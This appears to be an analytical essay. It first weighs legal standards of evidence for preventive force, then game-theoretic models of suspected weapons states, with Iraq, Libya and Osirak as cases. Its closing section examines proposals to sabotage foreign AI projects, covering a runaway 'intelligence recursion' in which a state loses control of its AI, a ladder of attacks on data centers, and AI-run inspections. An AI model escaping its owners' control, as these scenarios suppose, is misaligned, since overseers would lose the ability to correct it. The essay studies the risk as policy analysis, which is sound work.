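Waxman prefers a test of "reasonable necessity", a narrow exception to the need for Security Council approval. A government could act if the evidence, judged objectively, made force necessary, but sincere belief would not be enough. Blair's belief that Iraq was armed would count only so far as the intelligence supported it, which is roughly how the Iraq Inquiry later judged him. Waxman argues that his test balances the competing risks best, and that it and the Council's procedures can strengthen each other. For example, a government's decision would be easier to judge afterward if it had already shown the Council its evidence.

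It is hard to decide how much certainty is reasonable. During the 2008 campaign, Barack Obama's team said that preventive force should remain possible "when our intelligence is good and defensible", and Waxman asks what "good and defensible" means. He doubts that governments can often be nearly certain. In 1962 the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, could show the Security Council photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Waxman expects future cases to look more like Colin Powell's presentation on Iraq, in which circumstantial evidence, taken together, made an arsenal likely but far from certain.

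Powell's presentation is an awkward model because Iraq had no arsenal. A standard that accepts that kind of evidence would sometimes let a government attack a disarmed state, but one strict enough to exclude it would also rule out most of the evidence Waxman thinks governments will have. Waxman adds the safeguard that possessing the weapons is not a sufficient reason for force. The government would also need evidence of hostile intent, and must say what it thinks the other state intends to do.

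Waxman argues that rules of evidence reflect policy choices about which risks to run and how hard to fight the spread of weapons. This applies to the standard of proof, the burden of proof, and how the suspect's conduct is treated. For example, a rule might let other states presume that a country is armed if it keeps inspectors out. Obstruction can be weak evidence, as the earlier example showed, but the presumption might still be good policy because inspections are hard to run without some penalty for refusing them. However, a government that relies on the presumption is enforcing a rule about inspections and has not learned much about whether the weapons exist.

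The result of a flexible test also depends on who applies it. Soon after the fall of Baghdad, an essay from the Hoover Institution argued that the legal test should be whether force is necessary rather than whether an attack is imminent. The Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026) defends a similar reading of the *Caroline* test. The Hoover essay lists four factors, including the size of the threat and the likelihood that it will be realized, and concedes that allowing force against merely potential threats would "wreak havoc on international security". These factors are sensible and resemble the terms of the threshold formula. But the essay then states as fact the disputed claim that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and so wrongly concludes that the war passed every test.

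Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government lawyer, has proposed another objective test. Under it, a state that doesn't know where an attack will happen may still find it imminent if it has "a reasonable and objective basis" for that conclusion. An article in JUSTICE concludes that Israel would have met this test when it struck Iran in June 2025. American agencies did not think Iran had decided to build a weapon, so the test is flexible enough to count an attack that may be years away as imminent.

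### Clear and convincing evidence

O'Connell would give governments less discretion. She argues that a state may strike first only if it has clear and convincing evidence that an attack is under way, or that an enemy that has already attacked is planning to do so again. American courts place "clear and convincing" between the ordinary civil standard and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

She applies the rule to several cases. The United States could lawfully have attacked the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor, provided it had clear and convincing intelligence that the fleet had orders to attack. The United States met the standard in Afghanistan in 2001, because suspects arrested after September 11 indicated that more attacks were coming and NATO's members found the American evidence "compelling". Troops later captured documents there that confirmed the plans. A recent attack is strong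 evidence of intent, so a government that has just been attacked has much less to infer than one that faces a new laboratory or reactor.

Israel did not meet the standard when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. It offered no evidence that an attack was imminent, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency testified that his inspectors had found no unlawful weapons work. The Security Council condemned the raid unanimously. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, agreed that Israel had violated the Charter, in particular because it had not exhausted peaceful alternatives.

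O'Connell's rule requires an attack to be under way and sets a standard of proof, but the first requirement restricts governments more. Under the rule, even a government that was completely certain Iraq had anthrax would have had no right to invade. This makes the rule hard to evade by exaggeration, because leaders can claim certainty about a weapon nobody else can see more easily than they can invent a fleet at sea.

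For a single government that fears a real threat, however, obeying the rule can greatly increase expected losses. The law gives no percentage for clear and convincing evidence, so this example uses 75 percent as a rough figure. In the running example, the government's own threshold for attacking, p*, is 9 percent. If it is 50 percent sure of the threat, it expects to lose 10 by waiting and 3.25 by attacking, yet the standard would require it to wait. For its own threshold to rise to 75 percent, the extra loss from hitting an innocent state would have to be 44 instead of 0.5, more than twice the harm of the neglected threat. A government's own losses from a false alarm are unlikely to be that large, so the case for such a standard has to rest on its effects on other states.

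### A permission that every state can use

In *Preventive War* (2004), the legal philosopher David Luban argues against a general right to attack developing threats. He considers what would happen if states accepted such a right, rather than whether one particular attack would do more good than harm. Many pairs of rivals have some reason to fear each other's growing strength. A right to act on those fears would make war too common and give each rival a new reason to fear the other.

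Joyner reports that in 2003 India's foreign minister, Yashwant Sinha, said India had "a much better case" for preemptive action against Pakistan than the United States had in Iraq. O'Connell writes that the United States has never wanted other states to have a right to act preemptively.

Two rivals with the costs of the running example show how the argument works. Each puts a 10 percent probability on the other having a secret weapons project, which is just above the 9 percent threshold. Suppose also that a state loses 5 if the other attacks it, whether or not it has a project. The threshold formula left out this loss because the attacker does not bear it. The expected loss to each state is then as follows:

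| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **State attacks** | 1.85 | 6.85 |
| **State waits** | 2.00 | 7.00 |

Each state is better off by 0.15 if it attacks, whatever its rival does. If both attack, each loses 6.85, compared with 2 if both wait. If the two projects are independent, there is also an 81 percent chance that neither exists. In that case, the two governments will have fought a war over projects that did not exist, even though both used the correct formula and honest estimates.

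Each government's fear also adds to the other's. Once each knows that the other suspects it and may lawfully attack at 9 percent, it faces a likely attack rather than a 10 percent chance of a secret project. Whichever side attacks can claim to be acting in self-defense.

The example supports a higher threshold than either state would choose for itself, but not necessarily one of 75 percent. A shared permission to attack leaves both rivals better off when the expected gain from attacking exceeds the loss of 5 from being attacked, which happens at a probability of about 39 percent. Adding the target's loss to K in the original formula gives the same result, so a state that counted the harm it does to others would arrive at this threshold without any special rule. If the loss from being attacked were 10, the break-even point would be about 70 percent, close to O'Connell's standard. A fixed high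 standard therefore makes sense for invasions and air wars that devastate the target, but it would forbid some minor sabotage that both rivals would be better off allowing.

Careless estimates are another reason for a margin. If a government mistakes a 2 percent probability for 10 percent and attacks, it expects to gain 0.15 but loses 1.17 on average, and its target loses another 5. If governments typically overstated threats fivefold, a legal threshold of 45 percent would stop them from attacking when the true probability was below 9 percent. The same threshold would be too strict for a government that estimated well. Williams and colleagues, who favor a narrow right of preemption, warn that its requirements "may quickly become elastic", and they ask for certainty of attack partly for this reason.

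These arguments may not persuade a powerful state that can attack others but is safe from attack itself, because it stays in the left column of the table, where a low threshold benefits it. It has a reason to accept a common rule only if it cares about what its targets suffer or expects wars between other states to harm it. Luban makes an exception for attacks on rogue states, meaning militaristic governments with a violent record, an ideology that favors violence and a growing capacity for it. This limits the number of targets, but two hostile neighbors may each apply the description to the other.

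It is also uncertain how much legal permission affects what states do. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of condemnation did not seem to deter attacks on nuclear sites. O'Connell answers such doubts by citing an International Court of Justice judgment that a state confirms a rule exists when it breaks the rule but defends itself by claiming an exception. Joyner would stop treating the rules on force as binding law and keep them as political norms, which he thinks would influence governments about as much. In either form, a rule affects the decision to attack mainly by making a state that attacks mistakenly more likely to lose allies and face retaliation that other countries support.

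### Review before and after an attack

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue that force can be justified before an attack is imminent, because a government can already wrong other people by exposing them to a dire risk. But they do not trust states to judge such risks alone. Under their proposal, a government that wanted to use preventive force would have to present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to an impartial investigation afterward. If the investigators found that the government had been wrong, it would face penalties, such as compensating the victims. If they found that it had been right, the members that had opposed it would have to help pay for the operation and the rebuilding.

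Fining governments for false alarms would raise their threshold for acting without requiring any outsider to estimate the probability of the threat. In the running example, a penalty of 5 raises B from 0.5 to 5.5 and p* from 9 percent to about 30 percent. A government with good private intelligence could still act, while one that was merely suspicious would think harder first. Fining opponents of action when the threat proves real would serve the opposite purpose, by making them consider the harm of missing a real threat.

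The penalty does little to restrain a government that is sincerely overconfident. Leaders who are 90 percent sure they are right face an expected penalty of only 0.5. Investigators may also be unable to establish the truth after an air raid has destroyed the site, and no court could have penalized the United States for its mistake in Iraq. Prior review matters more in these cases because people who do not share the government's belief examine its estimate before it acts.

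A state facing a truly imminent attack can use its ordinary right of self-defense without first asking the Security Council, and a more distant threat generally leaves time for outside review. The usual objection that such review is too slow is therefore strongest in cases like Syria's reactor in 2007, where the weapon was years away but the chance to bomb safely might have ended within weeks. A public debate would also have warned Syria and given it a reason to start the reactor early. Secret review by a small panel, similar to NATO members' examination of the evidence against al-Qaeda in 2001, might reduce this problem, but any government on the panel could leak what it learned.

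Critics also say that review is often blocked because each of the Council's five permanent members has a veto. Joyner notes that the Council has never worked as a forum for authorizing force against weapons threats of this kind. Buchanan and Keohane suggest removing the veto from such decisions and, if the Council still fails to act, letting a coalition of democratic states decide under similar rules of accountability.

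The Security Council's refusal to authorize force may be correct. In March 2003, most of the Council wanted the Iraq inspections to continue, so removing the veto would probably not have produced an authorization, and the majority was right to doubt the case for war. A coalition of democracies might have been more willing to authorize it, as nearly thirty countries joined or supported the invasion. But allies often rely on the same intelligence, and when they do, their agreement adds no new evidence.

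## How a suspected state responds to a known threshold

The leaders of a suspected state can often guess how much suspicion will trigger an attack, and plan around it. Their choices affect how many suspected states are armed, how informative the evidence is and how much harm an attack prevents. The threshold formula leaves out these effects because it takes the leaders' plans as settled before anyone suspected them.

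### Comply, hide, hurry or bluff

Suppose a state's leaders value a finished weapon at 10 and would have to spend 1 on the program. An attack would cost them 20 and destroy the weapon. Their rival attacks half of the states that arm and a tenth of those that don't. Arming is then worth

−1 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −6

Staying unarmed is worth −2, a 10 percent chance of losing 20, so these leaders will comply.

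Now suppose the rival demands a proof of disarmament that nobody could supply, and so attacks half of the unarmed states as well. Arming is still worth −6, but staying unarmed is now worth −10. The rival threatens armed states exactly as much as before, yet arming has become the better choice. Let a be the chance of an attack on an armed state and u the chance of one on an unarmed state. If V is the value of the weapon, C the cost of the program and L the loss from an attack, arming pays when

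(1 − a)V − C > (a − u)L

Fear of attack discourages a state from arming only to the extent that a, the chance of attack if it arms, exceeds u, the chance if it does not. With these numbers, a state does better not to arm only while the rival attacks fewer than 30 percent of unarmed states. An Iraqi leader who believed Rumsfeld's claim that Saddam could not prove he had disarmed would have thought u was nearly as large as a.

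A state gains by hiding its program if doing so lowers a, the chance of an attack, by enough. Suppose burying the program raises its cost from 1 to 4 but cuts a from 50 percent to 20 percent. Arming is then worth 0, compared with −2 for staying unarmed, so the state arms even though the same threat would have deterred it from building an open program.

Hurrying helps the suspected state when the rival can attack only before the weapon is finished. If the rival has a 30 percent chance each year of finding and destroying the program, a three-year program has about a one-in-three chance of surviving, while a one-year crash program has a 70 percent chance. Even at twice the original cost, the crash program is worth −1, again slightly better than restraint.

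A state can also bluff by staying unarmed but leaving others in doubt. Bluffing saves the cost of the program and may deter other enemies, though it raises u.

### When a mistaken war can be rational

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study a strong state and a weak one. The weak state decides whether to invest in a weapon that takes time to produce, and the strong state can attack before the weapon is ready. Both know how much the weapon would shift the balance of power, but the strong state may not detect the investment.

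If the strong state could detect any weapons program, the weak state would not start one, because it would know that an attack would follow, and there would be no war. If the strong state can miss a program, the weak state may start one, hoping to finish the weapon before anyone notices. The strong state knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, so it will sometimes attack a state that has no program.

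In a simplified case, the strong state learns nothing about the program and attacks if it thinks the chance that a weak state is arming is above 9 percent. If weak states never armed, the strong state would leave them alone, so they would gain by arming. If they always armed, it would always attack, so they would gain by stopping. The pattern is stable only if weak states arm 9 percent of the time, because the strong state is then indifferent between attacking and waiting. A lower threshold therefore reduces arming, but with a threshold of 9 percent, 91 percent of attacks hit a state without a program, even though neither government has made an error of reasoning.

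In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) apply the model to the 2003 invasion. They expect war to be more likely when the strong state has poor information, and when the weapon would cause a large shift in power relative to the cost of a preventive war. They use the second condition to explain why the United States attacked Iraq but not North Korea, which really had a nuclear program. North Korea could do enormous damage with conventional weapons, so K, the cost of acting, was much higher. The United States also had few military options against North Korea even before it had a bomb, so it had less to lose if North Korea got one.

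The result depends on the weak state being unable to make a binding promise not to arm. The political scientist David Lake accepts that this problem mattered in the 2003 Iraq War, but argues that self-delusion also helped cause the war and that Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programs. Debs and Monteiro reply that a rational government could have chosen war given what it feared, but concede that their theory cannot explain why the Bush administration feared an Iraqi bomb so much. I think Lake's point about ignored evidence is harder to answer.

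UN inspectors were producing better information each month in early 2003. The model can explain why a government attacks when it cannot learn more, but not why it would cut short inspections that were working.

### Why an unarmed state may refuse to prove it

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, ask why a state with nothing to hide would keep inspectors out. In their model, a small power decides whether to try to build advanced weapons, and the attempt may fail. It can then refuse inspections or allow them, and inspections are always accurate. A big power decides whether to attack, and it knows what the small power has only if inspectors have reported.

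The small power doesn't know what kind of government it faces. A dove will not attack an unarmed state, a hawk attacks whether or not the small power is armed, and an opportunist attacks only if it expects little resistance. If each kind is equally likely and inspectors reveal everything, arming reduces the chance of an attack from two in three to one in three, because it deters the opportunist. If an attack causes a loss of 20, the weapon is worth about 6.7 for its deterrent effect alone.

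Without inspections, the big power cannot tell armed states from unarmed ones and has to treat them alike. Building a weapon then does not lower the chance of an attack, and is useful only for fighting if one comes. In the model, a small power whose arsenal is always visible always tries to arm, while one that can hide whether it is armed may not. Inspections can therefore cause a small power to arm.

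A bluff protects unarmed small powers only because some others really are armed. If none ever armed, opportunists would attack them all. In the model, armed states must also have a reason to keep quiet, since otherwise they would show their weapons and silence would expose the unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström assume that a few small powers are "crazy" and might share weapons with terrorists, so a state that reveals an arsenal risks looking like one of them.

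Whether ambiguity benefits the big power depends on how expensive the weapons are. If they are expensive enough, the small power will not build them even under inspection, and the big power loses nothing by insisting on inspection. If they are cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, so an opportunist would rather know whether it has weapons. At prices in between, ambiguity reduces arming so much that all three kinds of big power prefer it.

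All of this assumes that the big power cannot credibly promise to leave an unarmed state alone. If the small power could believe such a promise, inspections would no longer expose it to attack.

### How better intelligence changes both sides' choices

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a strong state that wants to attack a suspected state if that state has a bomb and to leave it alone otherwise. The suspected state can build a bomb secretly, refrain, or refrain and open its sites to prove it. The strong state gets an intelligence report that is right with a probability known to both sides, but it does not know how much the suspected state's rulers dislike inspection. Some rulers would open their sites to avoid an attack, while others would rather be attacked.

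In the paper's numerical example, rulers want a bomb badly. If keeping one is worth 1 to them, peace without one is worth only 0.15, and an attack on a state without one leaves them with 0.1. Nine in ten would never open their sites. The strong state's action threshold works out at 53 percent. The paper gives results for reports that are right 80 percent of the time, and its formulas also yield the other two rows here:

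| Accuracy of reports | States that build a bomb | Chance of attack if they build | Chance of attack if they refuse inspection but do not build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 48% | 89% | 89% |
| 80% | 74% | 88% | 50% |
| 95% | 6% | 85% | 4% |

When its intelligence is 80 percent accurate, the strong state attacks 37.5 percent of the time even when that intelligence correctly reports that there is no bomb. This is because 82 percent of the states that refuse inspection are building one, and a report of no bomb lowers that probability only to 53 percent, the threshold for attacking.

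At 95 percent accuracy, a state that builds is in about as much danger as before, but one that refrains is almost safe. The gap between a and u widens from 38 percentage points to 81, and few states build. The suspected state also benefits, and Jelnov and colleagues note that it might even want to leak information to its enemy.

Moderately accurate intelligence can make matters worse. As accuracy rises from 50 to 80 percent, the strong state trusts reassuring reports more, so a state that builds a bomb undetected is safer from attack, and more states build. Arming drops sharply only above a critical accuracy, where the strong state stops attacking after reassuring reports. The paper's formula gives a critical accuracy of about 86 percent in this example. The paper prints 82 percent, but the results quoted here do not depend on that figure.

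Very accurate intelligence also makes refusing inspection less suspicious. When intelligence is 95 percent accurate, even rulers who don't much mind inspection keep their sites closed, because they expect the spies to clear them.

At 80 percent accuracy, the mistaken attacks all fall on rulers who would rather be attacked than admit inspectors, because the other innocent rulers let inspectors in. Anyone who uses the model to explain a real war therefore has to show that the ruler had this preference.

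### Saddam Hussein's several audiences

Saddam Hussein may have deliberately left doubt about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Baliga and Sjöström quote a 2006 reconstruction by Kevin Woods and colleagues, which says Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons but "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought that would encourage his enemies to attack. Debs and Monteiro report that the Iraq Survey Group also concluded that he wanted to keep Iran, Israel and audiences at home uncertain.

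Suppose Iran had a 40 percent chance of attacking an Iraq it knew to be unarmed and a 5 percent chance of attacking one it was unsure about. If an Iranian attack would mean a loss of 20 for Saddam, keeping Iran unsure reduced his expected loss by 7. If an American invasion would also mean a loss of 20, he was better off keeping Iran unsure as long as this raised the chance of invasion by less than 35 percentage points. But Jelnov and colleagues write that he did not expect coalition ground forces to reach the heart of Iraq. If he thought he would lose only 5 from an American attack, he would have seen keeping Iran unsure as the better choice even if it made the attack certain. His mistake would then have been about how much the Americans would harm him, and better American intelligence about his weapons would not have corrected it.

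As Saddam saw it, Iran resembled the opportunist in Baliga and Sjöström's model, a state that attacks the weak. The United States was closer to the strong state that attacks because it fears a weapon. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* includes both kinds of adversary, one inclined to attack a weak state and another inclined to attack a state that is growing strong. It fits Iraq's position better than a model with a single enemy, because evidence that Iraq had no such weapon would have reassured the United States but might have tempted Iran to attack.

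Some of Iraq's behavior was odd for a government that depended on a bluff. It publicly denied having the weapons, let inspectors return in November 2002 and destroyed missiles in front of them. The testimony may also be skewed, because officials explaining a defeated regime to its conquerors had reason to blame Saddam's calculations. He probably did value the doubt about his weapons, but nobody can say how much of Iraq's poor cooperation it explains.

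In *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser consider a ruler who has no bomb but wants to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad. This describes Saddam Hussein less well, because there is strong evidence that he doubted until the last moment that the United States would invade.

### Libya's disarmament

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs, and then let American and British experts remove equipment. Supporters of the Iraq war credited Libya's decision to the invasion, which had begun nine months earlier. American soldiers had captured Saddam Hussein six days before the announcement.

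Others credit diplomacy. Martin Indyk, who took part in secret talks with Libya for the Clinton administration, said that Libyan representatives offered in 1999 to give up the weapons programs. Libya wanted to escape sanctions and had been negotiating for years about the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland.

The earlier offer is good evidence that Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, did not need the Iraq war to want a deal. But Libya kept buying centrifuge parts until October 2003, when Western governments intercepted a shipload of them, so wanting a deal had not been enough to end the program. The war may have raised Qaddafi's estimate of a, the danger of staying armed. The talks gave him reason to think that disarming would make him safer, which lowered u. He would comply only if a exceeded u, and we can't tell from a single case how much of that gap came from the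 war and how much from the talks.

In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Qaddafi, whom the rebels then killed. NATO intervened because of his violence against Libyan civilians, not his old weapons programs. North Korea's foreign ministry nevertheless described the 2003 agreement as a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. Other leaders who saw it that way would expect disarming to protect them less, whatever the United States promised.

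### Osirak and its aftermath

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds that Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor in 1981, the usual example of a strike that worked, had mixed effects. The attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb, but it also led Iraq to start a secret weapons program. The program was very inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was on the verge of being able to make nuclear weapons. In 2002, Rumsfeld cited the program's progress as a failure of intelligence.

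If she is right, Israel delayed one route to a bomb but helped lead Iraq to choose another. The raid's net effect depends on what Saddam would have done with the reactor. Suppose Iraq would have had a 30 percent chance of getting a bomb without the raid. If the raid reduced that to 24 percent, it prevented a fifth of the harm, so e was 0.2. In the running example, that gives a threshold of 33 percent instead of 9. If the raid raised the chance to 36 percent, e was negative, and bombing the reactor to prevent an Iraqi bomb would not have been justified at any level of certainty about the reactor.

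Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, ask more generally whether bombing nuclear facilities affects proliferation. There are few historical cases to study. Attackers also choose targets they expect to be able to destroy, so past strikes may have been more successful than a strike on a typical program would be. And nobody can observe how fast a bombed program would have advanced without the attack.

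*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from International Security, concludes that the record does not support claims that air strikes always achieve their aims. Limited strikes may halt a program for a time, but a state with advanced nuclear capabilities may respond by intensifying its efforts. Such strikes can also drive a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security, a danger that Iran's missing uranium illustrates. The first strike on a program may be the most effective, because the state will bury and disperse whatever it builds next.

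### Which reactions move the threshold

Deterrence lowers the threshold. If an attack on a real program persuades other states not to start one, the attacker gains more than the harm it prevents in the target. Call the extra benefit D. The threshold becomes

p* = (K + B) / (eH + D + B)

In the running example, a deterrent benefit D of 4 lowers p* from 9 percent to about 7. Attacking an innocent state has the opposite effect on onlookers, who learn that restraint may not protect them. If their fear adds 4 to B, the extra harm from hitting an innocent target, the threshold rises to 27 percent without the deterrent benefit, or 22 percent with it. Although the two effects are the same size here, fear among innocent states matters more because most targets near a low threshold are innocent.

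If the target rebuilds underground, e falls and the threshold rises. If the next program is harder to find, the attacker may also face a larger threat later with less warning.

When a suspected state hurries, waiting for better evidence becomes more dangerous, which lowers the probability of weapons intent at which attacking now is better than inspecting first. But if states hurry because they expect to be attacked on slight suspicion, a government that lowers its threshold in response gives them a reason to hurry more. It would do better to make slow, open civilian programs safe from attack.

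Bluffing does not change p*, but it weakens the evidence. In the earlier example, obstruction of inspectors raised a 2 percent suspicion to about 3 percent. If bluffing increases the share of unarmed states that obstruct from six in ten to eight in ten, the same obstruction raises the suspicion only to 2.2 percent.

A government that wants fewer states to arm can also keep its threshold the same and make innocence easier to establish. In the first example, restraint was worth 4 more than arming. Ending all attacks on unarmed states would raise that margin to 6. To get the same margin by threatening armed states more, the rival would have to raise their chance of being attacked from 50 percent to about 57 percent, without attacking any more unarmed states.

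## Proposals to sabotage foreign AI projects and the evidence they would act on

Since 2025, some writers have proposed that states should threaten to sabotage foreign AI projects they consider too dangerous. Yet an AI project's main equipment is computer chips in large buildings, which look much the same whatever their owner plans to do with them. Governments have misjudged even weapons programs, in Iraq and elsewhere, although those programs need equipment that an inspector would recognize.

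The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain lasting dominance through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems.

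### Why rivals would fear a bid for superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of it could invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond. They describe two levels of advantage. At the lower level, the state could overpower its rivals without threatening their nuclear deterrents, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure. At the higher level, it could locate every hidden nuclear submarine or build a missile shield that stopped any retaliation, so its rivals could no longer deter an attack.

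The gap could open quickly if the state handed AI research to AI, a process the paper calls an "intelligence recursion". Suppose one AI system could do world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its owner ran 10,000 copies. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a rival that began a few months behind might never catch up. The paper also predicts that a state running such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it, which would endanger every other country too.

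By this argument, a rival has reason to act whether or not the state keeps control of its superintelligence. If the state keeps control, it can dominate its rivals, and if it loses control, the AI itself may threaten them. The rival therefore doesn't need to know whether the state's leaders are planning a conquest. In the Syrian and Iranian cases, the leaders' intent had to be established separately.

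But a third outcome is possible, in which the project produces useful software and leads to neither dominance nor disaster. The paper's own diagram of an American superintelligence project includes such an outcome. The United States outpaces China and keeps control but gets neither superintelligence nor a decisive weapon, and Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. The more likely this third outcome is, the less harm sabotage can be expected to prevent.

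### The ladder of interference

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses in order of severity:

1. Espionage against the project and its staff.
2. Covert sabotage, which they compare to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets, which they think would probably be unnecessary.
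5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They also propose ways to keep a dispute from escalating to the most severe measures. Rivals should explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They should also build data centers far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The model for this agreement is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Governments should also stop smugglers from supplying AI chips to terrorists and small outlaw states, which might not respond to threats as a great power would.

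The paper also recommends inspections, so that a state need not rely on spies alone to tell a destabilizing project (one that looks like a bid for dominance or seems likely to escape control) from a data center that runs consumer services. Since human inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, it suggests that AI systems could one day examine the code on site and report only whether the project complied, though it calls this idea speculative.

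### The trigger

The paper says that a state can expect rivals to disable its project if "*any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". It does not specify how probable or harmful a risk must be to count as unacceptable.

If any rival can decide to sabotage a project, the decision falls to whichever one is most frightened or worst informed. If five states are watching a harmless project, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a bid for dominance, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 41 percent. Nuclear deterrence is less vulnerable to this problem because retaliation is triggered by an attack that everybody can see.

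*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes MAIM as preemption and compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The original paper's term, "preventive sabotage", is more accurate, because a state practicing MAIM might act against a project still years from superintelligence. The comparison also suggests how uncertain the evidence may be, since American agencies did not believe before either war that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

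### What a state would have to believe

A government would need to hold three beliefs about a project to justify sabotaging it under MAIM. The table lists the signs writers have offered for each belief, with an innocent explanation.

| Belief | Signs offered | Why an ordinary company might show them |
|---|---|---|
| The project aims at superintelligence | Public statements, national plans, ties to the armed forces | Ambitious goals attract investors and staff, and most large firms deal with their government |
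| It is close to success | Chips, data centers, energy use, skilled researchers, new algorithms | Chatbots and cloud services need the same things |
| Success would be dangerous | AI that does research without people, fortified sites, refusal of inspections | Automation saves money, and companies protect their property and trade secrets |

Jason Ross Arnold writes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that all the major American laboratories have named artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) or superintelligence as their goal. China's leading laboratories talk instead about the national goal of world leadership in AI by 2030. If stated ambitions were good evidence, China would have a stronger case for sabotaging American companies than the United States would have for sabotaging Chinese ones. Hendrycks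 and colleagues themselves write that powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" meant to eventually produce superintelligence.

Other writers infer the aim of Chinese projects from China's political system. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) examines seven Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. He argues that any Chinese company can serve as an instrument of state power. A 2017 law compels organizations to help the intelligence services, and the policy of military-civil fusion is meant to give the army access to commercial advances. His recommendations include security tests and a published assessment of each new Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, but not sabotage.

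The intelligence law applies to every Chinese company, so it doesn't show which of the seven, if any, is making a bid for dominance. At most, it raises the prior probability for all of them. All seven also sell or give away ordinary products. Tencent's chatbot passed 50 million daily users during the 2026 Lunar New Year holiday, when several Chinese companies promoted their chatbots with gift giveaways and a televised gala.

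Chinese developers also publish many of their models for anyone to download. This is some evidence against a plan for sole possession of the most powerful AI, although a company could publish one model and keep a better one to itself. Remler sees a different danger in the spread of Chinese models, because foreign users may come to depend on them and the party may gain influence. Both concerns could be justified. But if a government treated publication as a bid for influence and secrecy as a bid for dominance, a company could not look innocent whatever it did. Iraq faced a similar problem in January 2003, when it could be held against Iraq both if inspectors found warheads and if Iraq handed warheads over.

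**Nearness to success.** Hendrycks and colleagues call computing power the most robust way to track AI capabilities, and cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 0.95 between computing power and scores on standard tests. Computing power is therefore a good way to tell a serious project from a minor one, but it is much less useful for ranking the leaders. If the leading laboratories' computing power varied only a tenth as much as that of all the models in such an analysis, and the other influences on scores varied as before, a correlation of 0.95 would fall to about 0.3.

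In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled leading systems but took far less money and equipment to develop. Arnold notes that officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. He proposes that governments watch for new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data, which are harder to detect by satellite than buildings are.

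CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes another approach to AI that an observer counting chips might miss. Scientists in Beijing proposed in 2021 that AI might reach general intelligence by interacting with natural environments as well as learning from large amounts of data. China is testing a version of this in Wuhan and plans to extend it nationwide. The approach had attracted little attention abroad.

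A project could succeed technically and still not threaten anyone's survival. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja, who report this objection, reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. So a government's estimate of the danger depends heavily on how fast it expects AI to improve itself, and it cannot learn that speed from photographs of a rival's data center.

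The same evidence can also weaken one of the two reasons for fearing a project while strengthening the other. Good safeguards make the owner less likely to lose control of the AI but also make it more useful as a weapon, so they should reassure a rival only if it mainly fears an accident rather than domination.

### Chips, staff and secrecy

A commercial laboratory needs huge numbers of chips to train its models, and more to run them for customers. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. A Chinese analyst who took heavy spending as a sign of a bid for dominance would have to suspect all four. The laboratory will also hide its methods from competitors. Because few people have the skills, it will compete for the same researchers as a secret government project.

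Suppose 95 percent of projects aimed at superintelligence would buy chips on a huge scale, 90 percent would hire leading researchers and 95 percent would keep their methods secret. Suppose the shares among large commercial laboratories are 50, 75 and 80 percent. If the three signs were independent, they would raise a 5 percent suspicion that a project is aimed at superintelligence to about 12 percent. But a company that has spent billions on chips will need researchers to use them and will have secrets to protect, whatever its purpose. If staff and secrecy add nothing once the chips are known, the suspicion rises only to 9 percent.

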